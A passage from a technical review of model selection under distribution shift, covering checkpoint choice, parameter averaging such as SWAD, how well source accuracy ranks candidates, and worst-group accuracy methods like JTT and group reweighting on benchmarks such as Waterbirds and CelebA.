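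Stopping earlier does not reliably help either. In the activity-recognition study, the oracle tended to pick earlier steps than source validation did. For one network, TS2Vec, the average was about step 3,500 instead of 4,700. But when Liu and colleagues always took the earliest eligible checkpoint on PACS, target accuracy was 79.98%, compared with 80.73% for the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy and 80.40% for an eligible checkpoint chosen at random. Whether it is better to stop earlier or later evidently depends on the data and the network.

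Liu and colleagues also used leave-one-domain-out validation to choose the checkpoint, for ERM and VREx on Office-Home and TerraIncognita. They trained 216 extra networks, each with two of a dataset's four domains withheld, and picked the step with the best average accuracy on withheld sources. With fixed hyperparameters, target accuracy was 0.03 to 0.59 points lower than with source validation across the four combinations of method and dataset, but calibration error on the target was also lower in all four. Whether the extra training is worthwhile therefore depends on whether better calibration matters more than a small loss of accuracy for the model's intended use.

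Calibration error is a poor way to choose checkpoints without the accuracy limit. On Office-Home, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest calibration error picked step 0 in 94.4% of runs and gave an average target accuracy of 2.55%. The network at step 0 has pretrained features but an untrained classifier. It gives each of the 65 classes a probability of roughly 1.5% and is right about that often, so it is very well calibrated even though its predictions are useless. Negative log-likelihood avoids this failure because it is lower when the correct class has a higher probability. Choosing by negative log-likelihood alone gave a target accuracy of 60.4% on Office-Home, about half a point less than choosing by source accuracy.

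### Averaging checkpoints instead of choosing one

If late checkpoints are hard to tell apart, one solution is to average their parameters into a single network. The averaging happens once, before use, so the final model runs no slower than any one checkpoint.

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the parameters after every update between a start and an end step, both chosen using the source validation loss. Averaging starts at the first step whose loss isn't improved on in the next few evaluations. It ends when the loss rises above a tolerated multiple of its value at the start step and stays there for several evaluations. Suppose the losses are 0.60, 0.42, 0.35, 0.36, 0.38, 0.43, 0.44 and 0.46, the tolerated multiple is 1.2, and both tests look at three evaluations in a row. Averaging then starts at the third evaluation, where the loss is 0.35, and ends at the sixth, the first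 of three with a loss above 0.42 (1.2 × 0.35). A small error in either end point matters little because the average includes so many other updates.

Cha and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging in terms of flat minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Moving to a new domain changes the loss surface, so the loss should rise less for a network near the centre of a flat region than for one at its edge. In their measurements on PACS, ordinary training tended to end near the edge, while the average was closer to the centre.

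They also prove a bound on target error that uses the highest source loss within a radius γ of the chosen parameters. Like the earlier bound of Ben-David and his co-authors, it includes a distance between domains, but it adds a term that grows with the number of parameters. For 23 million parameters, as in ResNet-50, and 8,000 training images, that term is about 45 even if the parameter space is only twice as wide as γ. The loss in the theorem never exceeds 1, so the bound can motivate searching for flat regions but cannot predict a model's target error.

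The benchmark results are much stronger evidence. On the five real DomainBed datasets, SWAD averages 66.9%, against DomainBed's 63.3% for ERM. It gains 2.6 points on PACS, 1.6 on VLCS, 4.1 on Office-Home, 3.9 on TerraIncognita and 5.6 on DomainNet. These gains are far larger than those of the specialised methods in DomainBed, and the averaging needs no target labels. Part of the DomainNet gain probably comes from longer training, though, because SWAD trained for 15,000 updates there instead of DomainBed's 5,000. Ordinary ERM trained for 15,000 updates reaches 43.6% on DomainNet, 2.7 points above the baseline used in the comparison.

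Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, use a simpler procedure that does not need a validation loss to set the interval. If θₛ stands for the network's parameters after update s, the averaged parameters at step t are

(1 / (t − t₀ + 1)) · (θ at t₀ + … + θ at t),

where averaging starts at t₀, soon after the start of training. They evaluate the averaged network throughout the run and keep the version with the best source validation accuracy. This still involves choosing a checkpoint, but the choice is easier. At the four TerraIncognita locations, the rank correlation between source and target accuracy within a run was 0.21, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.03 without averaging, and 0.90, 0.83, 0.67 and 0.52 with it.

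Across five datasets, averaging raised this correlation on 19 of 22 target domains. It lowered the correlation on two of the VLCS collections and on PACS photos, where it fell from 0.09 to −0.38. These figures cover the whole run, including early checkpoints that do badly everywhere, so they can't be compared with the near-zero correlations that Liu and colleagues found among nearly equal checkpoints. Some of the improvement probably comes from smoother accuracy curves. If source and target accuracy both rise throughout a run, their correlation is 1 and the best choice is the last checkpoint.

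The argument for why averaging steadies the link between source and target accuracy starts from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. For a suitable average, the expected target loss of a single model equals the ensemble's loss plus a variance term, which measures how much single models differ from the ensemble. Late updates can change predictions on the target while barely affecting source accuracy, adding variance that source validation can't detect. Suppose an image's "dog" score minus its "cat" score is +2, −1, +2, −1 and +1 at five checkpoints. The predicted class changes from each checkpoint to the next, but the average difference is +0.6, so the ensemble predicts "dog".

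Averaging parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging predictions when the checkpoints are close together. Arpit and colleagues show this by expanding each checkpoint's prediction around the averaged parameters. The first-order terms cancel because the checkpoints' deviations from their average sum to zero, so only smaller curvature terms remain. Averaging reduces variance, so target accuracy changes less from step to step, and stopping somewhat too early or too late lowers it less. Averaging does not remove errors that all the checkpoints share. It also does not solve the problem of choosing between separate runs, where Arpit and colleagues still found a poor rank correlation between source and target accuracy.

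They also combined the averaged networks from six runs into an ensemble, which reached 68.0% with ResNet-50, about 4 points above their ERM result. An ordinary ensemble of six networks without parameter averaging reached 66.8%, so most of that gain came from combining six models, which takes six times as much compute to run as one. Before fixing one starting point for the average across all datasets, they examined how it affected target accuracy on PACS and TerraIncognita. This is a much weaker use of target data than tuning the starting point for each target, but someone with only source data could not have made the choice in the same way.

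Later results suggest averaging helps, though by less than the original comparison indicated. Liu and colleagues tested a simplified form of SWAD on Office-Home in 180 new runs, using only the checkpoints saved every 100 steps. Average target accuracy was 62.62%, compared with 60.85% for the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy and 60.97% for their own rule. The gain of about 1.8 points over the highest-source-accuracy checkpoint is less than half the original 4.1, but the runs covered five training methods rather than only ERM, and the averaging was much sparser.

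The rerun's accuracy also depended on the batch normalisation statistics. Liu and colleagues recalculated these for the averaged network from 500 batches of source data. When they instead kept the statistics of the first checkpoint in the average, accuracy fell to 48.36%, because those statistics no longer fitted the averaged parameters. The original method avoids this mismatch when batch normalisation stays frozen throughout training. The rerun therefore tests averaging and recalculation together, and does not show how much each contributed.

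ERM++ also averages parameters, and makes other changes to training. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, its 0.8-point lead across datasets was not significant, although it gained 2.3 points with one network and 2.0 with another. Over all the hyperparameter settings and both kinds of shift, 52.9% of its runs beat plain ERM, and the average difference was zero.

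## How well source accuracy ranks candidate models

Late checkpoints from one training run are hard to rank by source accuracy because their accuracies are nearly the same. Separately trained networks can differ by tens of points, and researchers often find that source and target accuracy are positively correlated across many of them. This correlation is the main empirical argument for source validation, but even if it holds across hundreds of networks, it may be too weak to choose between the best two.

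### Rank correlation and regret

If d is the difference between a candidate's rank by source accuracy and its rank by target accuracy, Spearman's rank correlation for n candidates without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Regret is the target accuracy lost by taking the top-ranked candidate instead of the best one in the pool. Zaveri's average shortfall of 0.943 points for source validation is a regret. Rank correlation counts mistakes anywhere in the ranking, while regret depends only on which candidate comes first, so the two can disagree. Here are five made-up candidates with two possible targets:

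| Candidate | Source accuracy | Accuracy on target X | Accuracy on target Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 88 | 75 | 71 |
| C | 86 | 66 | 72 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 73 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 74 |

On target X, only A and B are in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.9, but choosing A loses 5 points. On target Y, the rank correlation is 0, but choosing A loses nothing because A happens to be the best model.

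Suppose that each extra point of source accuracy comes with one extra point of target accuracy on average, and that candidates scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one candidate leads another by 0.3 points on the source, its expected lead on the target is also 0.3 points. The difference between two independent deviations has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points. The probability that the leader is better on the target is Φ(0.3/2.8), or 54%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability rises to 64% for a source lead of 1 point, 86% for 3 points and 96% for 5 points.

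The same relation gives a high rank correlation when the candidates' source accuracies vary widely. If source accuracies are normally distributed, the rank correlation is 0.98 for a standard deviation of 10 points, 0.43 for 1 point, and 0.14 for 0.3 points. The high figure comes from easy comparisons, such as a network at 60% against one at 85%, where nobody needs a selection rule.

Selection is mostly a choice among the few candidates at the top. In this example, taking the one with the 0.3-point lead beats tossing a coin by only 0.15 points of target accuracy on average. Among five candidates with equal source accuracy, a random choice has an expected regret of about 2.3 points, and source accuracy cannot reduce it. (Part of the scatter is seed noise, which no rule can predict.)

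### Surveys of many networks

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between source and target accuracy on satellite images, camera-trap photographs, variants of the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a synthetic task of estimating objects' poses. The correlations held across architectures, hyperparameters, amounts of training data and lengths of training. They were weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon-17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals.

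A broader survey gave a more mixed picture. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. They grouped 36 datasets into ten tasks, including PACS, DomainNet, TerraIncognita and SVIRO. They trained each network on one dataset and tested it on others from the same task, for a total of 172 pairs of source and target. Four patterns appeared:

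- Target accuracy rises steadily with source accuracy.
- Networks with almost the same source accuracy, usually close to 100%, have very different target accuracies.
- Every network does badly on the target, whatever its source accuracy.
- Source and target accuracy show no clear relation.

The rank correlation averaged 0.49, with each task weighted equally. Wenzel and colleagues calculated it separately for each pair before averaging, because pooling easy and hard datasets can create a trend that exists in none of them. If accuracies were normally distributed, this correlation would mean that source accuracy puts two randomly chosen networks in the right order about 67% of the time. The figure would usually be lower for two networks near the top.

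Source accuracy tracks target accuracy much more closely when both are averaged over many datasets. Ranking the nine architectures by average source accuracy gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by average target accuracy. DeiT, a vision transformer, is the best on both (89.9% and 63.6%), and DenseNet169 is the worst on both (85.5% and 55.7%). Averaging cancels deviations specific to one target, so source accuracy is a better guide to which architecture is good in general than to which network will be best at one new hospital. Even in the averages, ViT-B and ResNet50 have the same source accuracy (87.6%) but differ by 2.2 points on the target.

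Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on additional held-out domains predicted target accuracy better than source accuracy did. They trained each network on a single domain and measured it on the others, so holding domains out did not reduce their training data. Zaveri got no reliable gain from selecting with held-out domains, but his task was harder. Holding domains out left him less training data, and he measured the target accuracy of the selected settings rather than correlation over a wide pool.

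Wenzel and colleagues never saw target accuracy fall systematically as source accuracy rose. They concluded that anyone who wants a more robust model should concentrate on maximising source accuracy.

### Pools in which the relation reverses

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, dispute that conclusion with a different pool of models. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that earlier researchers had trained on Camelyon-17 with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, source and target accuracy moved in opposite directions as the length of retraining changed, although source accuracy varied only within a narrow range.

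To cover a wider range, they also trained classifiers in sets of 24, with a penalty whenever two classifiers in a set responded to the same features in the same way. Some of these 24,000 classifiers had lower source accuracy and higher target accuracy than any from standard training. In the plots that cover this wider range, target accuracy rises with source accuracy up to a peak and then falls.

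The downward slope within each network is easy to miss when the networks are plotted together, because the starting networks differ in target accuracy. When Teney and colleagues kept only the standard classifiers retrained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, they got a vertical line like the one in the survey by Wenzel and colleagues. That survey had also narrowed the learning rate and training length to four combinations, chosen to include the best models for each architecture. A pool chosen this way has many architectures but relatively few models that stopped early or fit the source imperfectly.

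Teney and colleagues then trained standard models on five more datasets and found inverse relations of varying strength in four:

| Dataset | Task | Relation between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Assign abstracts from a later period to one of 172 categories | Clear trade-off, within and across training methods |
| Waterbirds | Tell two classes of bird apart when the background is misleading | Clear trade-off, within and across training methods |
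| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Trade-off when the whole network is fine-tuned, minimal with frozen features |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits from a later period as male or female | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital | Mostly positive |

The Yearbook result shows why a correlation over the whole pool is not enough. Most of the plot supports source validation, but the exception is among the models anyone would consider using.

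A model with a lower source error can have a higher target error. Suppose a stable feature predicts an outcome with a mean squared error of 0.50 in both domains. A second feature, a shortcut, equals the outcome plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the source. Adding the shortcut to a linear model fitted on the source cuts the source error to 0.17. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 on the target, the same model's target error is 1.83, compared with 0.50 without the shortcut. Teney and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear regression, an extra shortcut feature always lowers the source error, and that it raises the target error if the feature's noise changes enough between domains. This can happen when the shortcut's correlation with the outcome becomes much less reliable, even if it doesn't reverse as colour's does in Colored MNIST.

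Label errors can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to make the correlation between source and target accuracy negative. For example, a network might memorise wrongly labelled training images by their irrelevant details. This may do little harm on the source but cause errors on a target where those details are different.

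### How selection on source accuracy hides a trade-off

Suppose five versions of a network have source accuracies of 92%, 94%, 96%, 97% and 98%, and target accuracies of 70%, 76%, 79%, 77% and 72%. Source validation selects the last version, with a regret of 7 points. If a study selects versions this way for ten training methods and publishes only those, its plot will have ten points, all near 98% source accuracy. That range is too narrow to show whether target accuracy rises or falls with source accuracy, and the plot omits the version that reached 79% on the target.

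Teney and colleagues give two examples. One study compared network architectures with domain generalization methods after keeping only the models with the highest source accuracy, so it could not have found a method whose benefit requires giving up some source accuracy. Another study, which introduced the Spawrious benchmark, tuned its baselines for source accuracy, and all of them reached 98% to 99%. It accurately reported no correlation between source and target accuracy, but it could not have found one when the source accuracies were so close together.

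DomainBed's source-validated results have the same limitation. Its oracle results partly avoid the problem because oracle selection can choose a candidate with lower source accuracy, as it probably did for IRM on the hardest Colored MNIST domain. Measuring the regret of source validation requires the target accuracy of every candidate, including those that source validation rejected.

None of this shows how common reversals are. Teney and colleagues say that the frequency is difficult to estimate, and many of their comparisons are between versions of the same network trained for different lengths of time. Their experiments show that trade-offs occur on realistic data, but not that a practitioner should expect one.

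### Benchmarks that reward source accuracy

Whether a reversal appears also depends on the benchmark's target domain. In the regression example, suppose the shortcut's noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 on the target instead of 2. The model with the shortcut then has a target error of 0.34, higher than its source error of 0.17 but lower than the 0.50 of the model without it. The two models break even at a standard deviation of 1, and below that the benchmark ranks the model with the shortcut higher, even though the domain has shifted.

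Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading benchmarks are misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the strong positive relation between source and target accuracy disappears when those conditions hold. They base their argument on an audit in which most datasets still had the positive relation. The audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

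Stanford HAI also describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on treated patients but misses the condition in patients still waiting for a diagnosis. If the X-rays from both the source hospitals and the benchmark's target hospital show treated patients, source validation will appear to work well on the benchmark but may still select a model that relies on the tube.

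This affects how far results from tests of selection rules generalise. On five of the seven DomainBed datasets, choosing ERM models by source validation seemed to lose almost no accuracy. If models with higher source accuracy also do better on the target domains of those datasets, they are an easy test for a rule that maximises source accuracy, and a rule designed to avoid shortcuts has little room to improve on it. The same applies to Zaveri's comparisons on VLCS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita, although TerraIncognita's large oracle gap suggests it is a harder test than the other two.

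However, keeping only the benchmarks where source and target accuracy are not positively related would bias the test against source validation, which would be bound to do badly on them. A benchmark can be misspecified for studying shortcuts and still be typical of the shifts a particular user will meet. A fair comparison of selection rules would report regret separately for targets with and without the positive relation, because an average over both mostly reflects how many of each the researchers included.

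The relation between source and target accuracy can also vary within a single target dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect, a method that searches a target dataset for subsets where the positive relation does not hold. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets in which higher source accuracy predicts lower target accuracy, some containing more than half of the target examples.

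Overall target accuracy can hide such a majority. Suppose that, for each extra point of source accuracy, accuracy falls by 0.2 points on 60% of the target examples and rises by 1.5 points on the other 40%. Overall target accuracy then rises by 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.48 points. Choosing the model with the highest source accuracy therefore works well for the target as a whole but poorly for a clinic whose patients resemble the 60%.

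Searching for examples with a negative relation will tend to find some by chance, so the subsets are more convincing if the examples in each have something in common and if the relation also holds for models not used in the search. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues describe their subsets as semantically coherent. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they also separated out the examples that models got most wrong, to avoid confusing shortcuts with images that are simply hard to classify.

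### Which shifts and which candidates

Source accuracy ranks candidates best when the target poses the same task in a slightly different form. For the networks Wenzel and colleagues tested, accuracy on ImageNet was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for artificially corrupted versions of the source images and 0.49 for naturally different targets. Changing image quality therefore disturbs the ranking less than moving to a new dataset, though Miller and colleagues found exceptions among the corruptions of CIFAR-10. Changes of style fall in between, and the PACS and DomainNet results in earlier sections do not suggest that style alone reverses the ranking.

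How well source accuracy ranks models depends as much on the candidates as on the shift. Different architectures usually differ widely in source accuracy, and a five-point lead is worth acting on unless the user suspects that a shortcut will fail in the new domain. Variants of one network differ much less. Liu and colleagues found near-zero rank correlations among nearly equal checkpoints, which is about what the slope-one example predicts for candidates a few tenths of a point apart.

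When candidates are near 100% source accuracy, small differences between them can matter more on the target, but they are also harder to use for ranking. The straight line that Miller and colleagues report appears after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p) and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Suppose the line has a slope of one on that scale and a network with 90% source accuracy reaches 70% on the target. Improving source accuracy from 90% to 90.5% then raises target accuracy by 1.0 point, while improving it from 99% to 99.5% raises target accuracy by 2.4 points. But with 2,000 validation images, the difference between 99% and 99.5% is only ten images, and any scatter around the line adds to the uncertainty.

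Saturation does not fully explain the vertical patterns, though. Wenzel and colleagues point out that if the source data were merely too easy to show which networks were better, the same networks should perform best on every target. Instead, their ranking appeared to be largely random from one pair of datasets to the next.

### Fine-tuned versions of large pretrained models

Many recent methods start from CLIP, a model trained on at least 400 million examples to match images with captions. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing an image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Starting from CLIP raises benchmark scores considerably, but the higher scores do not show whether source accuracy can identify the best of several fine-tuned versions.

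In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied which target images a fine-tuned CLIP model classifies correctly. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of each image and its correct class name, using five DomainBed datasets. This alignment score strongly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning on the source domains. Accuracy was close to zero for some poorly aligned images and nearly perfect for well-aligned ones. Similarity to the nearest image in a large pretraining collection was a much weaker predictor.

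They then split the datasets at a score of 0.21, after removing images below 0.15, where too many labels were wrong, and images above 0.4, which often contained the class name as written text. Every method did poorly on the less aligned part. CLIPood, a recent method, did slightly worse there than an older combination of feature regularisation and parameter averaging. On the well-aligned part, some methods beat a model trained on the target domain.

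If pretraining largely determines which images a model gets right, fine-tuned versions of one CLIP model will tend to get the same images right. Their target accuracies would then be similar, so regret would be small, but higher source accuracy would also be weak evidence of higher target accuracy. This is an inference, because Teterwak and colleagues compare methods and do not test how well source accuracy ranks fine-tuned versions. Their alignment score cannot replace source accuracy, because computing it requires target labels.

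Teterwak and colleagues found evidence that the data used to pretrain candidate models include images from the benchmarks' target domains. A candidate can therefore do well on sketches because it was pretrained on many of them, and it may not keep its lead on a type of image that is rare on the internet. Web-scale pretraining makes the usual benchmarks less reliable for testing how well any selection rule works on new domains.

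Pretraining does not remove shortcuts in the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models help with changes of style but do not solve the problem of correlations that change between domains. This problem is likely to persist with larger datasets because, according to Teney and colleagues, more examples from a biased collection reproduce the bias.

The language-model evidence in these studies comes from small, fairly old networks. Teney and colleagues tested BERT-tiny, a very small pretrained language model, on CivilComments. When they trained only a linear classifier on its frozen features, the version with the best source accuracy was close to the best on the target. When they fine-tuned the whole network, source and target performance usually peaked at different times. They also cite an earlier experiment in which BERT models fine-tuned with different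 random seeds had similar accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but varied widely on HANS, a test designed so that shortcuts for that task fail.

So pretrained models can have the same problem as networks trained on ImageNet, but it isn't known how much accuracy is lost by using source validation to select among current pretrained models. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune one CLIP model under, say, 64 settings, select by source accuracy, and report regret separately for well-aligned and poorly aligned target images. Repeating the test with several pretrained models would show whether source accuracy is more useful for choosing the starting model than for choosing how to fine-tune it.

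## Gains in worst-group accuracy that depend on group labels

Subpopulation shift is an easier setting than the experiments so far, in which the target domain contributed nothing to training. Here the test data contain the same groups as the training data, only in different proportions. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, and the worst group is often the rarest. Measuring this accuracy requires group labels, and many methods that train without them still use them in validation.

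The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Suppose model A uses only the background, while model B uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group. On validation images with the same proportions, A has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%, while B has 90% for both. Someone choosing by average accuracy would pick A. To choose B by its worst-group accuracy, they would first need the background of each validation image to be labeled.

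Most studies add three more datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up only 1,387 of 162,770 training photographs. In MultiNLI (also called MNLI), sentence pairs with negation words such as "never" are more likely to be contradictions. In CivilComments, toxicity is correlated with mentions of certain demographic groups.

Some methods use group labels in training, such as group DRO, which here weights groups instead of domains. Others use them only in validation, to set the learning rate and regularisation and to decide when to stop. Using them in validation resembles the oracle in multi-domain benchmarks, except that anyone who knows the groups can collect the labels from source data. The papers discussed here disclose this use, but readers can easily misread "no group labels in training" as "no group labels".

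### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, propose a method (JTT) of this kind. It has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary ERM model for T epochs (passes through the training data) and collect the training examples it gets wrong. These form the error set E.
2. Train a new model that counts each example in E k times and every other example once, so that it minimises k · Σ (loss on E) + Σ (loss on the rest).

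The method assumes that a briefly trained model first learns the easy rule of classifying birds by background, so its mistakes should include many of the birds on the wrong background. The published rates for Waterbirds imply an error set of roughly 260 images: 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. With k = 50, the 49 waterbirds on land count as much as 2,450 images outside the error set.

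More than half of this error set is waterbirds on water, which the background rule classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misclassifies them because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing these images from the error set lowers worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of JTT's benefit therefore comes from giving more weight to a rare class, which requires only class labels.

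The result depends heavily on T. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy is high when T is between 40 and 60 epochs and is lower outside that range. If the first model trains for too long, it can fit every training example and leave the error set empty. The result also depends on k, since k = 1 turns the method into ERM.

Liu and colleagues tuned JTT, CVaR DRO and LfF (Learning from Failure) twice, once for average and once for worst-group validation accuracy. CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the fraction of training examples with the highest losses. LfF trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples the biased model finds hard. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

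| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Tuning with group labels raises JTT's worst-group accuracy by 24.2 points on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA. These gains are larger than JTT's leads over ERM when both methods are tuned with group labels, which are 14.1 and 33.9 points. Without group labels, JTT scores below the 72.6% and 47.2% that ERM reaches with them. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, which make it easier for a network to memorise the training images from rare groups instead of learning to recognise new ones.

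### Labels in training or in validation

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared JTT and group DRO with four simple ways of balancing the data. Reweighting draws examples from rare classes or groups more often, and subsampling discards examples until every class or group is as small as the smallest. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each of the four datasets, with five runs per setting. They chose the setting and the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy, then recorded how much the test result fell when they chose by average validation accuracy instead. The last column below subtracts that drop.

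| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy, selected with group labels | Worst-group accuracy, selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

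The two reweighting methods give the clearest comparison because they differ only in the labels they use. Reweighting reaches 63.1% with no group labels, 61.2% with labels only in training, 76.2% with labels only in validation, and 78.4% with labels in both. For this method, validation labels add 13 to 17 points and training labels add at most about 2. Having labels only in training is artificial, though, since anyone who had labelled the whole training set could set part of it aside for validation.

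JTT leads ERM by only 0.6 points here, compared with an average of 16.2 points in the original paper. Most of the change comes from ERM, whose average is 12.2 points higher than in the original. On CelebA, it rises from 47.2% to 79.7%. Idrissi and colleagues tried very strong weight decay and very small batches and allowed ERM to stop at any epoch, and the selected CelebA run had a weight decay of 0.1. They did not isolate the cause, but JTT has almost no lead over a well-tuned ERM. When models are selected by average accuracy, JTT is 3.5 points worse than ERM.

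When to stop training matters as much as the other settings. On Waterbirds, the best group DRO run peaked around epoch 6 of 360, and the best group reweighting run around epoch 3. Group subsampling was much less sensitive to these choices. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, it lost 1.5 points, while the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12. Subsampling removes the link between background and bird from the training data, so tuning has less to correct. It leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, yet reaches 89.1%, the highest Waterbirds score in the study.

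Balancing the groups works better on some datasets than on others. On MultiNLI, group DRO reaches a worst-group accuracy of 78.0%, and the next best method reaches 69.6%. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain negation words, so balancing discards or rarely uses a lot of data to remove a fairly mild shortcut.

### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

Average accuracy is a weak alternative to group labels, because someone without group labels still has class labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested class labels as an alternative. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, applies 20 methods to 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method, then reran the selected setting with three new seeds, training more than 10,000 models in all.

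On six of the datasets, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule loses compared with an oracle that picks the stopping point where that accuracy is highest. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

| Rule, using no group labels | Average over six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | −1.8 | −5.0 | −0.4 |
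| Highest class-balanced accuracy | −2.7 | −4.4 | −1.3 |
| Smallest accuracy difference between classes | −2.7 | −6.1 | −1.9 |
| Highest worst-class F1 | −5.1 | −13.4 | −5.4 |
| Highest AUC | −8.4 | −12.2 | −10.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −15.0 | −18.6 | −30.9 |

Yang and colleagues chose hyperparameters by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, and on average the methods lost less than two points compared with group-labelled validation. They contrast this with drops of over 20% from selection by average accuracy, which they attribute to Idrissi and colleagues. In the Idrissi results, however, the average loss across the four datasets exceeds 20 points only for class subsampling, and the mean over the seven methods is 16.5. The two studies use different datasets, but group labels seem very valuable when the alternative is selecting by average accuracy,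 and much less so when it is selecting by worst-class accuracy.

Selecting by worst-class accuracy works when the worst group belongs to a rare class that the model does poorly on overall. In the original JTT experiments on CelebA, ERM correctly classified 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women, compared with 99.3% of other men and 95.1% of other women. Weighted by each group's share of the training data, its accuracy is about 87% on blond people and 97% on everyone else. Stopping training at a point where the model predicts "blond" more readily will usually raise accuracy for both blond men and blond women, so worst-class accuracy rises along with worst-group accuracy.

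But blond men are only 5.7% of blond people. A change that raises accuracy by 10 points for blond men alone raises worst-class accuracy by less than 0.6 points. This may be why the rule loses more on CelebA than on any of the other five datasets.

Worst-class accuracy fails completely when the shortcut works equally well for every class. In the Waterbirds training data, the background matches the bird for 95% of landbirds and 95% of waterbirds. On validation data with those proportions, the background-only model A has a worst-class accuracy of 95% and still ranks above model B. Class-balanced accuracy also ranks model A above model B.

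The Waterbirds validation set does not have those proportions, which makes results on this dataset hard to interpret. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of images in the whole dataset. Subtracting the training images leaves 775 waterbirds on each background, and 2,722 landbirds on land against 2,721 on water, so background and bird type are unrelated in the validation and test images combined. If the validation set has the same balance, the background-only model scores about 50% on it, and even plain average accuracy is enough to reject the model without group labels, although building such a set required knowing the groups.

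Some papers undo this balance when they calculate averages. Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 97.3% for ERM on Waterbirds, which matches its four group accuracies only if each group is weighted by its share of the training set. The average would be about 86% if the groups were weighted by their shares of the test set. They probably calculated the validation average in the same way as the reported one, which would explain why tuning for it did so badly.

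### What remains without group labels

With no group labels in training or validation, ERM averages 59.9% worst-group accuracy over the 12 SubpopBench datasets, JTT 60.1%, and LfF 52.9%. Compared with ERM, JTT gains 18.7 points on CheXpert but loses 9.3 on CelebA and 12.2 on CivilComments. These results don't support the claim that JTT or LfF generally improves worst-group accuracy when models are selected without group labels.

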